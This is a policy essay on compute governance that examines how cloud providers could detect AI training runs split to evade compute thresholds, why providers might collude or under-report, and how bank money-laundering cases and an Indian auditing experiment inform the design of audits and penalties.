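A compute threshold for each training run gives customers a reason to split a run into parts, just as the $10,000 reporting limit led bank customers to split their cash transactions. Splitting transactions to avoid reporting, known as structuring, is a crime even if the money is honestly earned and the parts go to different banks.

The bank also has a duty under an aggregation rule to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Deposits at different branches count together. The rule does not require the bank to find out what the customer deposited at other banks, so the criminal offence has to cover transactions that the bank's total leaves out.

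A similar rule for compute would be harder to apply, because the provider cannot directly see whether two jobs trained the same model. Two jobs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP make a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP only if they did, whereas two bank deposits of $6,000 always make $12,000. A laboratory that trains twenty unrelated models in a year may use more compute in total than a competitor that trains one very large model, without any one run coming near the threshold.

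The time window is also harder to choose. One business day suits cash deposits, but a training run takes months and may have gaps between its parts. A rule for compute would have to specify how far back a provider must look, and therefore how long it must keep records.

### How Seferis and Fist would detect a split run

In a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Seferis and Fist offer the most detailed answer to compute structuring. They consider it easiest for an evader to split training into successive jobs, because each job continues from the partly trained model the previous one produced and little changes except the accounts. A developer might also run the parts simultaneously and have them exchange updates, or disguise a training run as something else, such as serving a finished model or simulating the weather.

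Their method rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
- Those providers can record the hardware and traffic data in the first table above without reading the customer's code or data.
- They can identify their customers.
- They can report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central body, using identifiers in place of names.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months. The usual run takes about 100 days.

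The last assumption is about what counts as success. Even if an evader could eventually train a frontier model, Seferis and Fist call the outcome "effectively safe" if evasion stretches the work to three years or more, because the frontier will have moved on and others will have had time to react. That is a reasonable aim for a government that wants to keep track of the leading models. It is less reassuring if the concern is a particular dangerous capability, because a model with that capability may be just as dangerous three years late unless someone has used the time to build defences.

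The first algorithm classifies each job as "training", "potentially training" or "non-training". A job counts as training if the customer declares it as such. For any other job, the algorithm compares total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between machines, each with its own threshold. Bandwidth helps identify training because the machines in a conventional training run exchange updates about as large as the model after nearly every step. A job that reaches all three thresholds is classified as training, one that reaches one or two as potentially training, and one that reaches none as non-training.

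Seferis and Fist set the threshold for total operations far below the legal one. For a legal threshold of 10^26, they suggest 10^24, so that a job that uses a hundredth of the reportable compute is still counted when compute is later added up.

This test shows only whether a job could have been training. A popular chatbot that runs on thousands of closely connected chips could exceed all three thresholds, and the algorithm would then wrongly label it "training". Seferis and Fist accept such errors because they think a missed training run is much worse than an unnecessary inspection.

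They also argue that a customer cannot defeat the test by disguising a job, because the customer can only add activity to it. Fake internet traffic may make training look like a public service, but the chips still have to perform the same operations. This argument is convincing for total operations and speed, but less so for bandwidth, because a different training method can reduce the traffic between machines. They themselves cite experiments that reduced it by a factor of 500.

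The second algorithm adds up the compute of one customer's possible training jobs. It checks every period between the start of the customer's earliest job and the end of its last. Within each period, it adds jobs that follow one another, adds simultaneous jobs only if they exchange more than a set amount of data, and then checks combinations of both. If the total reaches the legal threshold, or the average speed reaches a separate limit, the algorithm flags the customer for inspection.

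Suppose a customer runs three jobs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, one after another. None reaches 10^26, but each is well above 10^24, so the algorithm adds them to get 1.2 × 10^26. It does this whether or not the jobs trained the same model, so the inspector has to find out whether they did.

The limit on speed matters more than the limit on total operations. Seferis and Fist want the speed limit set so low that a developer who stays below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. For a model that takes 10^26 operations to train, the limit would be between 0.8 and 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, the peak speed of roughly 800 to 1,100 H100s. The Bureau's export-control threshold of 12,000,000 TPP has a quite different purpose but is equivalent to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, just below that range. Applied to every customer, a limit of this size would flag anyone who used about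 a thousand H100s for something that might be training, even for a few hours.

Whether a provider can detect a training run split into simultaneous jobs depends on how much data the jobs exchange. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of updates for a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B is 810 gigabytes. A million exchanges would total 810 petabytes, and a method that cut the traffic a thousandfold would still leave 810 terabytes. Seferis and Fist reason that a provider could spot this traffic because a training job normally doesn't need to exchange data with the outside world and the updates would occur at regular intervals. The one exception they concede is a method that trains the parts almost independently and combines them at the end, with very little communication. They cite an experiment of this type, but at a scale far below the frontier.

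**Reporting to a central body.** When the parts of a training run are split across companies, no single provider can see all the jobs. Seferis and Fist want each provider to report its large jobs, with a customer identifier, to a central regulator that could add up the compute across providers. They consider this technically easy but politically hard, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on the procedure. They suggest that providers might start by exchanging the information voluntarily.

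### An argument without a field test

Seferis and Fist did not test either algorithm on real or simulated cloud records. They argue that each type of structuring would exceed a threshold if the assumptions hold. They note that some cloud companies have published workload data, but that these data do not represent frontier training. The word "likely" in their title is fair for the technical part of the argument. The error rates are unknown, and a regulator would need them before deciding how many inspectors to hire.

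The printed version would also need two corrections. Its input is a list of jobs that are running or scheduled, but by the time a customer starts the third part of a split run, the first two will have finished. A working system would have to keep finished jobs on the list for at least the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow a developer. As written, the second algorithm gathers only jobs labelled "potentially training" and leaves out those labelled "training", which would exempt anyone who openly declared each part. The accompanying text shows that Seferis and Fist meant to include both. These mistakes are easy to correct, but a trial on real data would have exposed them.

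The assumption of fewer than ten providers looks doubtful for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. By Epoch AI's estimates, companies outside the five largest owners held about 200 times that capacity at the end of 2025, so more than ten companies can probably offer enough for such a run. The number of providers matters for reporting because a single large provider outside the system makes every total incomplete, although Seferis and Fist say that the precise number is not important.

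Seferis and Fist also cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. After two years, a threshold would have to be about nine times lower to catch the same capability. The method of adding up compute would not change, but it would apply to many more jobs each time the threshold was lowered.

### One developer behind several customers

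The second algorithm takes a single customer identifier as its input, so it can only add up compute across accounts that share that identifier. If a parent company rents chips from Amazon through one subsidiary and from Microsoft through another, the algorithm can combine their compute only if both providers know about the parent, use the same identifier for it, and send their records to the same place.

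Seferis and Fist list customer data such as names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and device identifiers, which can show who opened an account and where they logged in. But two subsidiaries with separate offices and bank accounts may have none of these in common, so a provider needs to know who owns and controls each customer to connect them. The November rule makes suppliers ask data centres for ownership information, but only about ownership or control from Macau and the embargoed countries.

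The method is designed so that one customer below the speed limit needs three or four years, which is only two or three times the 18 months that a developer would tolerate. If a developer can pass as even a few unrelated customers, that margin disappears. Identity checks and ownership records therefore matter at least as much as the algorithms' measurements.

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment submitted to the Bureau, proposed that providers use private set intersection to share the necessary records without handing customer lists to competitors. This cryptographic technique shows two parties which entries their lists have in common and conceals the rest. A provider would learn that a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere, but nothing about its rivals' other customers. Another way to limit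 the antitrust problem would be for companies to report only to the government.

The technique finds matching entries, so it has the same weakness as the algorithm if one owner appears under two names. Heim and Egan also start with customers approaching the threshold, but a customer who splits a run among many providers might not come near it at any of them. Seferis and Fist's method starts at a hundredth of the legal threshold, so it handles that case better but requires far more records.

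Heim and Egan also suggest a cruder check. American cloud companies would tell the Commerce Department twice a year how much compute customers in each region had contracted, including customers far below any threshold. A sudden rise from one country might mean that developers there were splitting their runs or sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. Regional totals cannot show which customers were responsible, but they do not depend on matching identities, so false names would not hide the rise as long as the provider assigned the customers to the right region.

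### Training across many sites

All of these methods are easier when a training run has to stay in one place, but that constraint is weakening, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). The paper distinguishes *distributed* training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from *decentralised* training, in which volunteers contribute computing power and nobody is in charge. Both use algorithms that let each site work alone for longer before exchanging updates, which often reduces communication by a factor of about 500.

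Large developers have ordinary reasons to split training across sites. A single site may not have enough electricity, for example. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, across several data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that Google intends to operate a campus of data centres as one system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect sites in different regions. Delays over long distances still limit this kind of training.

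If respectable developers routinely train across several sites, a training job that exchanges data with another location is no longer suspicious in itself, which weakens one of Seferis and Fist's arguments. The provider has to know what is at the other end. Kryś and colleagues think providers might detect simultaneous structuring from the volume of data and the internet addresses involved, but this will be difficult unless they share information. They also doubt that the regular timing of updates would always reveal a training run, because an evader could probably mask it.

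Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed today's reporting thresholds by spreading a training run over many small sites, which would weaken any rule based on site size.

This is compatible with Seferis and Fist's argument because the two papers assume different evaders. In Rahman's scenario, the developer buys its own chips and does not declare them, so no provider has any records. The authorities have to search by monitoring electricity use, internet traffic and satellite images, and by inspecting suspicious buildings. Seferis and Fist assume that the developer rents its chips from a few large companies, all of which keep records and report. A developer who spread a rented run over many small sites would still leave billing records at each one. Adding up providers' reports would miss chips that no provider reports. To find those, an authority would need to know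 where the chips went after they were sold.

Researchers also disagree about how far the new training methods will scale. Seferis and Fist discount the methods because the experiments they cite used models of no more than a billion parameters. That evidence is quickly becoming outdated. Kryś and colleagues describe decentralised models of around ten billion parameters in 2025, and Rahman checks the simulation against Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion. These models are still well short of the frontier, and Kryś and colleagues note that the decentralised models they examined did worse on benchmarks than conventional models of similar size.

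Rahman's own result is largely extrapolation. The simulator takes efficiency losses measured in published experiments and extends them to much larger models and compute budgets. In most of the simulated runs, the largest loss comes from averaging many copies of a model that have learned from different data. This step preserves between 15% and 90% of the compute's value, depending on the run. Nobody can be confident about a factor that varies so much until someone has trained a very large model this way. The estimate could as easily be too pessimistic as too optimistic, since Rahman describes the extrapolations as mostly pessimistic about performance, and Covenant-72B compressed updates better than the simulator's original settings assumed.

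A distributed run that crosses a FLOP threshold may also produce a weaker model than a single-cluster run using the same compute. In the simulations, a run of 10^26 FLOP over small sites yields a model about as good as a well-planned run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster, though even the smaller figure is twice the EU threshold. Rahman proposes requiring owners to register clusters above a certain amount of memory as well as above a certain speed, since a site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold.

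### Linked jobs and linked data centres

The November rule treats data centres as linked based on how they work together, for instance by balancing workloads, while Seferis and Fist's algorithm does so based on traffic between one customer's jobs. Either test can combine capacity that the other counts separately.

An operator might balance the work of many small customers between sites in Oslo and Bergen. The law would treat the two sites as linked, so the operator would have to count the capacity that covered companies use at both. Seferis and Fist's method would not combine simultaneous jobs at the two sites, because the customers' jobs do not exchange data with each other.

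A Chinese company might rent 500 H100s from an operator in Norway and 500 from an unrelated operator in Finland, and use them all for one training run. Each half would have about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but together they would have 15.8 million. The algorithm would add the two jobs together because of the traffic between them, but only if both operators reported to the same body and used the same identifier.

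The legal answer is less certain. The operators share no equipment and may not know of each other. However, the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes linked sites as ones that "share computing resources or workloads", and a single training run across both sites is arguably a shared workload. Even if the Bureau adopted that reading, a chip supplier would need a licence only if it had knowledge of the arrangement, and the Norwegian operator's customer records would show a tenant with 500 chips.

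## Why a provider might under-report or collude with a customer

Every method of adding up compute across accounts relies on providers' records, so any job a provider leaves out is missing from the total. Providers may leave jobs out for different reasons, and a remedy for one reason often does nothing about the others.

The most ordinary reason is neglect. A provider that spends too little on compliance, or never updates the software that flags large jobs, will miss some of those jobs by accident. Another reason is wilful blindness, which means choosing not to find out. A sales manager who suspects that three customers belong to one company might not ask, because the answer could oblige the provider to refuse them.

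In a side deal, a customer gives the provider something in return for not reporting what the provider knows it should. Employees can also make such a deal without their employer's knowledge, for instance by falsifying an account's ownership record for a bribe. A developer that owns its data centres needs no deal, because it can leave its own training run out of its reports.

### When hiding a run pays

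A company that cares only about money will hide a run if

detection probability × penalty < profit + side payment

Suppose a provider would lose $40 million of profit by reporting a run, and the customer offers another $10 million for silence. Hiding the run is then worth $50 million. If the authority detects one hidden run in ten, the penalty must exceed $500 million for hiding to lose money on average. If the authority detects half of them, a penalty above $100 million is enough.

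The profit in this condition includes only what the provider would lose by reporting honestly. A developer that only has to report its run can usually go ahead with it, so an honest provider keeps the contract and loses little. Under a cap, an honest provider has to turn the customer away and loses everything it would have earned. Caps therefore need larger penalties or better detection than reporting duties do, even for the same customer and chips.

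Large penalties also deter much less in practice. At a discount rate of 8%, a $500 million penalty that arrives eight years after the breach is worth about $270 million when the provider makes its decision. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is only $27 million, against a gain of $50 million. A company also can't pay more than it has, so a $500 million fine deters a cloud company with $200 million in assets no more than a $200 million fine would. The managers who approve the deal may have collected their bonuses and left before the authority finds out. Once a fine exceeds what the company can pay, increasing it doesn't help with any of these problems, but detecting breaches sooner and more often helps with all of them.

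### The customer can raise its offer

The condition treats the side payment as fixed, but a customer will offer up to the value it places on the provider's silence. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) sets out the three-party model that economists use for this problem. A principal (here, the regulator) wants to know what an agent (the developer) is doing and relies on a supervisor (the provider) who can see more.

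Tirole illustrates the model with a factory. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer tests a sample and reports to the owner. If the worker and the engineer cannot make secret deals, the owner can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed wage, because the engineer gains nothing by lying.

Secret payments change this result. The owner wants to pay the worker less when there are more faults, so the worker and the engineer can under-report faults and share the pay the worker would have lost. In the extreme case, where the owner observes only that the parts have arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to employ an engineer. If the owner can observe something else that depends on quality, she can tie the engineer's pay to it and recover some of the lost information.

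Tirole expects most hidden payments to take forms other than cash. A cloud customer might sign a longer contract or overpay for an unrelated service. He also argues that long relationships make collusion easier to sustain, which helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Anthropic's spending commitments to Amazon and Google run into the 2030s. Nothing suggests that any of these companies is exchanging business for silence about compute use, but a customer in a long relationship like these could return a favour in ways that an auditor would not recognise.

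The regulator can respond by rewarding the provider for reporting, but the reward must at least match what the customer's payment for silence is worth to the provider. Suppose that keeping a run hidden is worth $100 million to the customer, which would therefore pay up to that amount. A secret payment is worth less to the provider than it costs the customer, because the two have to disguise it and cannot enforce the deal in court. If half the value is lost this way, a reward of $50 million is enough to match the most the customer would pay.

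The one-half is only an illustration. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, models the loss as depending on the size of the stake and the accuracy of the supervision, among other things. A regulator therefore could not measure the loss once and rely on that figure afterwards.

The effective offer of $50 million also leaves out the profit on the contract and the penalty. If the provider has $40 million of profit at risk, it gains $90 million by staying silent. At a 10% chance of detection, the $500 million penalty from the earlier example offsets only $50 million of that, leaving a gap of $40 million. The regulator could close this gap by offering a $40 million reward for reporting, raising the penalty to $900 million or raising the detection probability to 18%.

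A developer that had already broken the rule would pay the provider more to keep quiet if the punishment were harsher. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, extended the three-party approach to company audits and found that raising a manager's punishment also raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor. If a tougher law doubled the developer's stake from $100 million to $200 million, the matching reward would rise from $50 million to $100 million. The tougher law would still discourage developers from breaking the rule in the first place.

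Kofman and Lawarrée also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but do not collude. A cloud provider is much closer to an internal auditor, because it collects the data anyway and depends on the customer for income.

Rewarding providers for reporting has drawbacks. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) points out that a regulator usually cannot tell which supervisors are honest, so it has to reward all of them for refusing bribes. Much of the money would go to providers that would have reported anyway. Paying Amazon $50 million to obey the law would also be hard to defend in public, although the government could take the money from the developer's fine. Finally, a reward is safe only for evidence that a provider cannot easily invent. Records of months of chip-hours, backed by electricity data, would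 probably qualify, but a suspicion alone would not.

A customer may also pay a provider in advance not to collect information it would have to report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) finds that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost. Chip-hours meet that condition because billing records them automatically. Tracing a customer's ultimate owner takes deliberate effort, so a customer would do better to pay the provider to skip the ownership checks.

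### When the provider is also the developer

The model does not help when the provider and developer are one firm. The reward works by giving the supervisor (the provider) a reason to act against the agent (the developer), and a company such as Google that trains on its own chips is both. It needs no side payment to stay silent, so it loses no value in a secret transfer. In the example, a reward would have to cover the developer's full $100 million stake, twice the amount needed for separate firms, and the government would in effect be paying the developer to obey.

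Penalties can still deter such a company, but they have to be larger because the regulator has lost its second source of information and is less likely to detect violations. Egan and Heim raise the option of requiring the company to keep records as other providers do, but it would still be reporting on itself.

A provider that owns part of its customer falls between the two cases. If exposure would cost the customer $100 million, a provider with a 24% stake, like Microsoft's in OpenAI, would lose $24 million on its shares by reporting, even if the customer offered it nothing to stay quiet. The stake discourages reporting as a side payment would, but it is legal and no value is lost in a transfer.

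### TD Bank

Banks have had duties like these for decades, and two recent criminal cases show how large institutions came to break them. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, to file inaccurate reports and to run a deficient anti-money-laundering programme.

TD Bank's main failure was its decision to save money. From 2014 to 2023, senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm" that did not allow the budget to grow from year to year, even as profits and risks rose, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The bank added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022. From January 2018 to April 2024, it did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion.

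People at the bank knew about the problem, so this went beyond neglect. Federal regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring. Fortune (2024) quotes one manager's email to another about a laundering scheme: "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." The bank told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers, and it let more than $5 billion move through accounts after deciding to close them.

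Three criminal networks together moved more than $670 million through the bank. One laundered over $470 million, largely as cash deposits, and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep processing the transactions, or about $1 for every $8,200 laundered. Staff then left the name of the person making the deposits out of legally required reports. In another scheme, five employees issued dozens of ATM cards to launderers, who used them to withdraw money in Colombia. U.S. Treasury (2024) remarks describe an employee who took bribes to open accounts for shell companies without the bank detecting it.

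A deterrence condition for the whole company is hard to apply to the gift cards, because the employees who took them had no reason to weigh a penalty of billions on their employer, and the bank gained little from what they did. A heavy corporate penalty deters such employees only if it makes the company supervise them better. A compute provider has some protection because large orders usually go through a sales team, so several people would have to keep quiet. But one employee could make several small accounts pass as unrelated customers by falsifying who owns them.

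TD Bank did not come forward. According to a court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice, the operator of the gift-card scheme pleaded guilty in 2022. The bank pleaded guilty two years later. Criminal investigators from the tax authority and the Drug Enforcement Administration worked on the case against the bank, with help from local police. The bank's regulators had known for years that its monitoring was weak, so the "detection probability" in the condition should be the probability that somebody detects the breach and punishes it.

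The bank agreed to pay about $1.89 billion to the Justice Department and $1.3 billion to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial-crime unit. Fortune puts the combined penalties at $3.1 billion. The sums announced by individual agencies add up to more because two banking regulators' penalties count towards the larger ones (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). FinCEN claims that the bank wilfully failed to report suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreement but neither admitted nor denied the other allegations.

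The penalties were more than four times the total that the three networks moved, and the bank can have earned only a small fraction of that total. This still does not show that large penalties fail to deter. The Justice Department's share was the largest penalty ever imposed under the Bank Secrecy Act, so executives setting budgets in 2014 had no reason to expect anything like it. The bank was also spending less on monitoring all its customers, and those savings may have been far larger than its profit from the three networks.

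### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, had a lucrative business at its Estonian branch serving customers who lived outside Estonia, including in Russia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks* (2022), the branch attracted these customers by letting them move large sums with little or no oversight. Employees conspired with them to disguise transactions, partly by using shell companies that concealed who owned the money. Between 2008 and 2016, the branch sent $160 billion through American banks for these customers.

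Those American banks were supposed to act as a check. They asked Danske about its customers, monitoring and controls, and would not have provided dollar accounts without satisfactory answers. By February 2014 at the latest, Danske knew from internal audits, regulators and a whistleblower that some customers were making highly suspicious transactions. It also knew that the branch's controls were inadequate, but it gave the American banks false information about both.

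*Danske Bank reaches $2 billion global AML settlement* (2022), by the law firm Willkie, recounts how a whistleblower's complaint led to an internal investigation and disclosures to the authorities. Danish prosecutors accused the bank in November 2018, and it pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2022, almost nine years after it had learned of the problem. It agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, of which the Justice Department would credit about $850 million for payments to the US securities regulator and the Danish authorities. *Money laundering and whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) uses recent bank failures to argue for paying whistleblowers out of fines.

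The three-party model fits Danske better than it fits TD Bank. Danske's branch had profitable customers who wanted secrecy, and it could share in their gains through the fees they paid for ordinary service. Those fees gave it a reason to protect them, so they didn't need to bribe it. A data-centre operator that rents most of its chips to one large customer would be in the same position.

### Heavy penalties and useless reports

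Raising penalties until no provider would risk concealment can backfire. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) shows how this can happen with banks, which face fines for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting a lawful one. If the fines are high enough, an honest but uncertain bank reports transactions that it barely suspects. In the extreme, it reports everything, and the authority learns no more than if it had received no reports.

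The same can happen with compute. Suppose a provider reviews 1,000 large jobs, ten of which break a rule, and its checks correctly classify 90% of both the lawful and the unlawful jobs. The checks flag nine of the ten breaches and 99 lawful jobs. Suppose also that each report costs the provider $20,000 in staff time and lost goodwill, and that the authority catches 10% of unreported breaches.

An honest provider will report a flagged job, which has a one-in-12 chance of being a breach, if the penalty exceeds $2.4 million. It will report an unflagged job, which has a one-in-892 chance, only if the penalty exceeds about $178 million. If the penalty is between these two figures, the authority receives 108 reports, nine of which concern real breaches. Above the higher figure, the provider reports all 1,000 jobs, so the authority can't tell from the reports which jobs are more likely to be breaches.

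At the same 10% detection rate, deterring the side deal in the earlier example required a penalty of more than $500 million. A single penalty for every missing report therefore cannot both deter the dishonest provider and leave the honest one free to use its judgement. The law could reserve the heavy penalty for deliberate concealment and impose a much smaller one for an honest misjudgement, but the heavy penalty would then depend again on proving intent, which is difficult.

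Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks think before filing one. The proposal assumes that banks are honest informants, in which case very high fines distort the information they provide without deterring any crime. TD Bank and Danske show that banks are not always honest. But most cloud providers probably are most of the time, and a reporting regime has to work for them too.

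The problem is smaller for reports that follow a fixed threshold, such as the banks' cash reports. An authority can check afterwards whether the bank should have filed, so the bank need not guess. But Takáts notes that structuring made fixed thresholds insufficient, so in 1996 the United States introduced a report for "suspicious" activity. It deliberately left the word vague so that launderers could not use simple rules to avoid being reported. Compute regulators face the same choice. A threshold for training runs is easy to enforce but encourages structuring, while a duty to report suspicious patterns of use catches some of that structuring but may lead providers to file too many reports.

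The evidence for "crying wolf" is suggestive but not strong. Takáts observes that in the decade before 2006, American fines and reports both rose while money-laundering prosecutions fell, but other changes in policing could explain this pattern. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses a stronger method, comparing Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections, with other banks as a control. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authority followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

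The two findings are compatible, since Takáts examines the size of fines and the Italian study examines the effect of inspections. An inspector can look at how a bank chooses what to report, whereas a fine depends only on what the bank missed. For compute, this is a reason to spend on inspectors before raising fines. There would also be fewer reports, because far fewer customers run large AI jobs than move money through banks. A regulator could read 1,000 reports a year, but investigating them all would be harder if each investigation required access to a customer's code.

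### Does the law reward not asking?

A "knowledge" standard like the one in export law, which includes awareness of a high probability, can make it more profitable for a provider not to investigate a customer. Suppose a data-centre operator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new customer belongs to a Chinese group, and that the contract would bring $40 million in profit. A 20% chance is probably not "high", so under a pure knowledge standard the operator could accept the customer. If it investigated, it would have a 20% chance of having to refuse the contract, an expected loss of $8 million, and it would gain nothing. The law can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a prosecutor then has to show what the operator suspected.

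Mandatory checks remove the advantage of not knowing by making it an offence not to ask. If a customer's file contains no ownership record, the authority does not have to prove anyone's state of mind. This works well against plain neglect, reasonably well against wilful blindness, and less well against a company that deliberately carries out the checks badly. TD Bank's programme looked adequate on paper, and an inspector who only confirmed that it existed would have passed it.

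**Strict liability** makes the provider responsible for a breach whether or not it knew. This removes the need to prove knowledge, but the deterrence condition must still hold. In the example, with a $500 million penalty and 10% detection, the operator would face an expected penalty of $10 million if it accepted the customer without asking. Asking would cost an expected $8 million in lost profit, plus the cost of the inquiry, so it would be worthwhile if the inquiry cost less than $2 million. With a $300 million penalty, the expected penalty would fall to $6 million and the operator would again do better not to ask.

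It also punishes a careful provider that a customer has deceived, and it encourages providers to refuse anyone with a foreign connection or to file defensive reports. A company that audits its own past contracts may create evidence against itself. Lower penalties for companies that come forward can reduce this last problem. TD Bank received a 20% penalty reduction for partial cooperation and remediation even though it had not voluntarily disclosed its wrongdoing, so the discount for voluntary disclosure would have to be noticeably larger to encourage it.

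**A duty to resolve red flags**, like the one in the November 2026 remote-access rule, falls between these two standards. Under it, the operator can no longer protect its supplier by staying silent, but it can still lie, as Danske did when the American banks asked about its controls.

For compute, the best combination is probably a short list of mandatory checks, a modest penalty for omitting them regardless of intent, and a much heavier one for concealment or false answers. The modest penalty would give honest providers little reason to flood the authority with reports, and the heavy one would apply to concealment and lies, which leave better evidence than a vague suspicion does. Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud, and its answers to the American banks were central to the case. A data-centre operator that had to answer specific written questions about its customers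 would take a similar risk with each false answer.

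## Audits and whistleblower rules that make collusion harder

Mandatory checks do little against a provider that completes every form and hides the run anyway. Someone has to compare the forms with what the provider did, and in most industries that is an outside auditor whom the audited company chooses and pays. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters, and on what happens when a regulator changes the arrangement, comes from factories in western India.

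### An experiment with 473 factories

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

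Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

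- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the worst quarter earned $700.

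To check how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the engineers also made unannounced repeat measurements at a sample of the other plants. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

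The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the change. Some cheating remained, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the engineers found there.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but this result is less secure than the one on reporting. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest audits cut pollution only among the worst polluters, and Duflo and colleagues explain this by the fact that only those plants were likely to face a serious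 penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where the excess was under half the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which of them made reports more accurate, though two results hint that pay and checks both mattered. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also reported more accurately at plants still under the old rules, presumably because they thought a check could happen there too. Two years may also be too short to judge the changes, since the engineers could eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

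### The same rules for a data centre

An auditor of a compute provider would have to determine whether the provider reported every customer and job that the law covers. The authority could assign the auditor by lot and pay them from a fund that all providers contribute to in proportion to their capacity. A provider could object to a particular auditor over a stated conflict of interest, such as work for a competitor, but could not pick the replacement.

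A second team would redo a random fifth of the auditor's work. If the auditor had traced the owners of 100 customers and calculated their chip-hours, the second team would repeat this for 20 of them from the original contracts and usage logs. The auditor's fee would depend on how well the two sets of results agreed. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the repeat checks never audited the same class of plants, so they were not competing with the auditors for clients. A government laboratory could do the repeat checks for compute.

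The Gujarat design does not carry over easily to cloud providers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the profession needed to audit AI developers does not yet exist. If only three firms can do the work, random assignment will repeatedly send the same auditor to the same provider, and the second team may consist of the first team's former colleagues. An auditor also needs time to learn a large cloud company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complicated clients for longer than a year, but this gives auditor and client more time to become friendly.

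Trade secrets are another obstacle, because a cloud provider's logs may show how its customers build their models, whereas a factory's waste water reveals little to a competitor. To protect these secrets, the auditor can work on the provider's premises and take no records away, but this gives the provider more control over what the auditor sees.

The most serious difference from pollution audits is that nobody can measure a training run after it has ended. A plant that pollutes on Monday will usually still be polluting ten days later, so a second water sample tests the first. For a finished training run, both teams would have to rely on the provider's logs. If the logs are false, the teams' results will still agree and the auditor will earn the accuracy bonus. Repeat checks are therefore much better at exposing a lazy or bribed auditor than a provider that falsifies its own records. To catch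 the provider, the auditor needs evidence from elsewhere, such as chip sales or electricity use.

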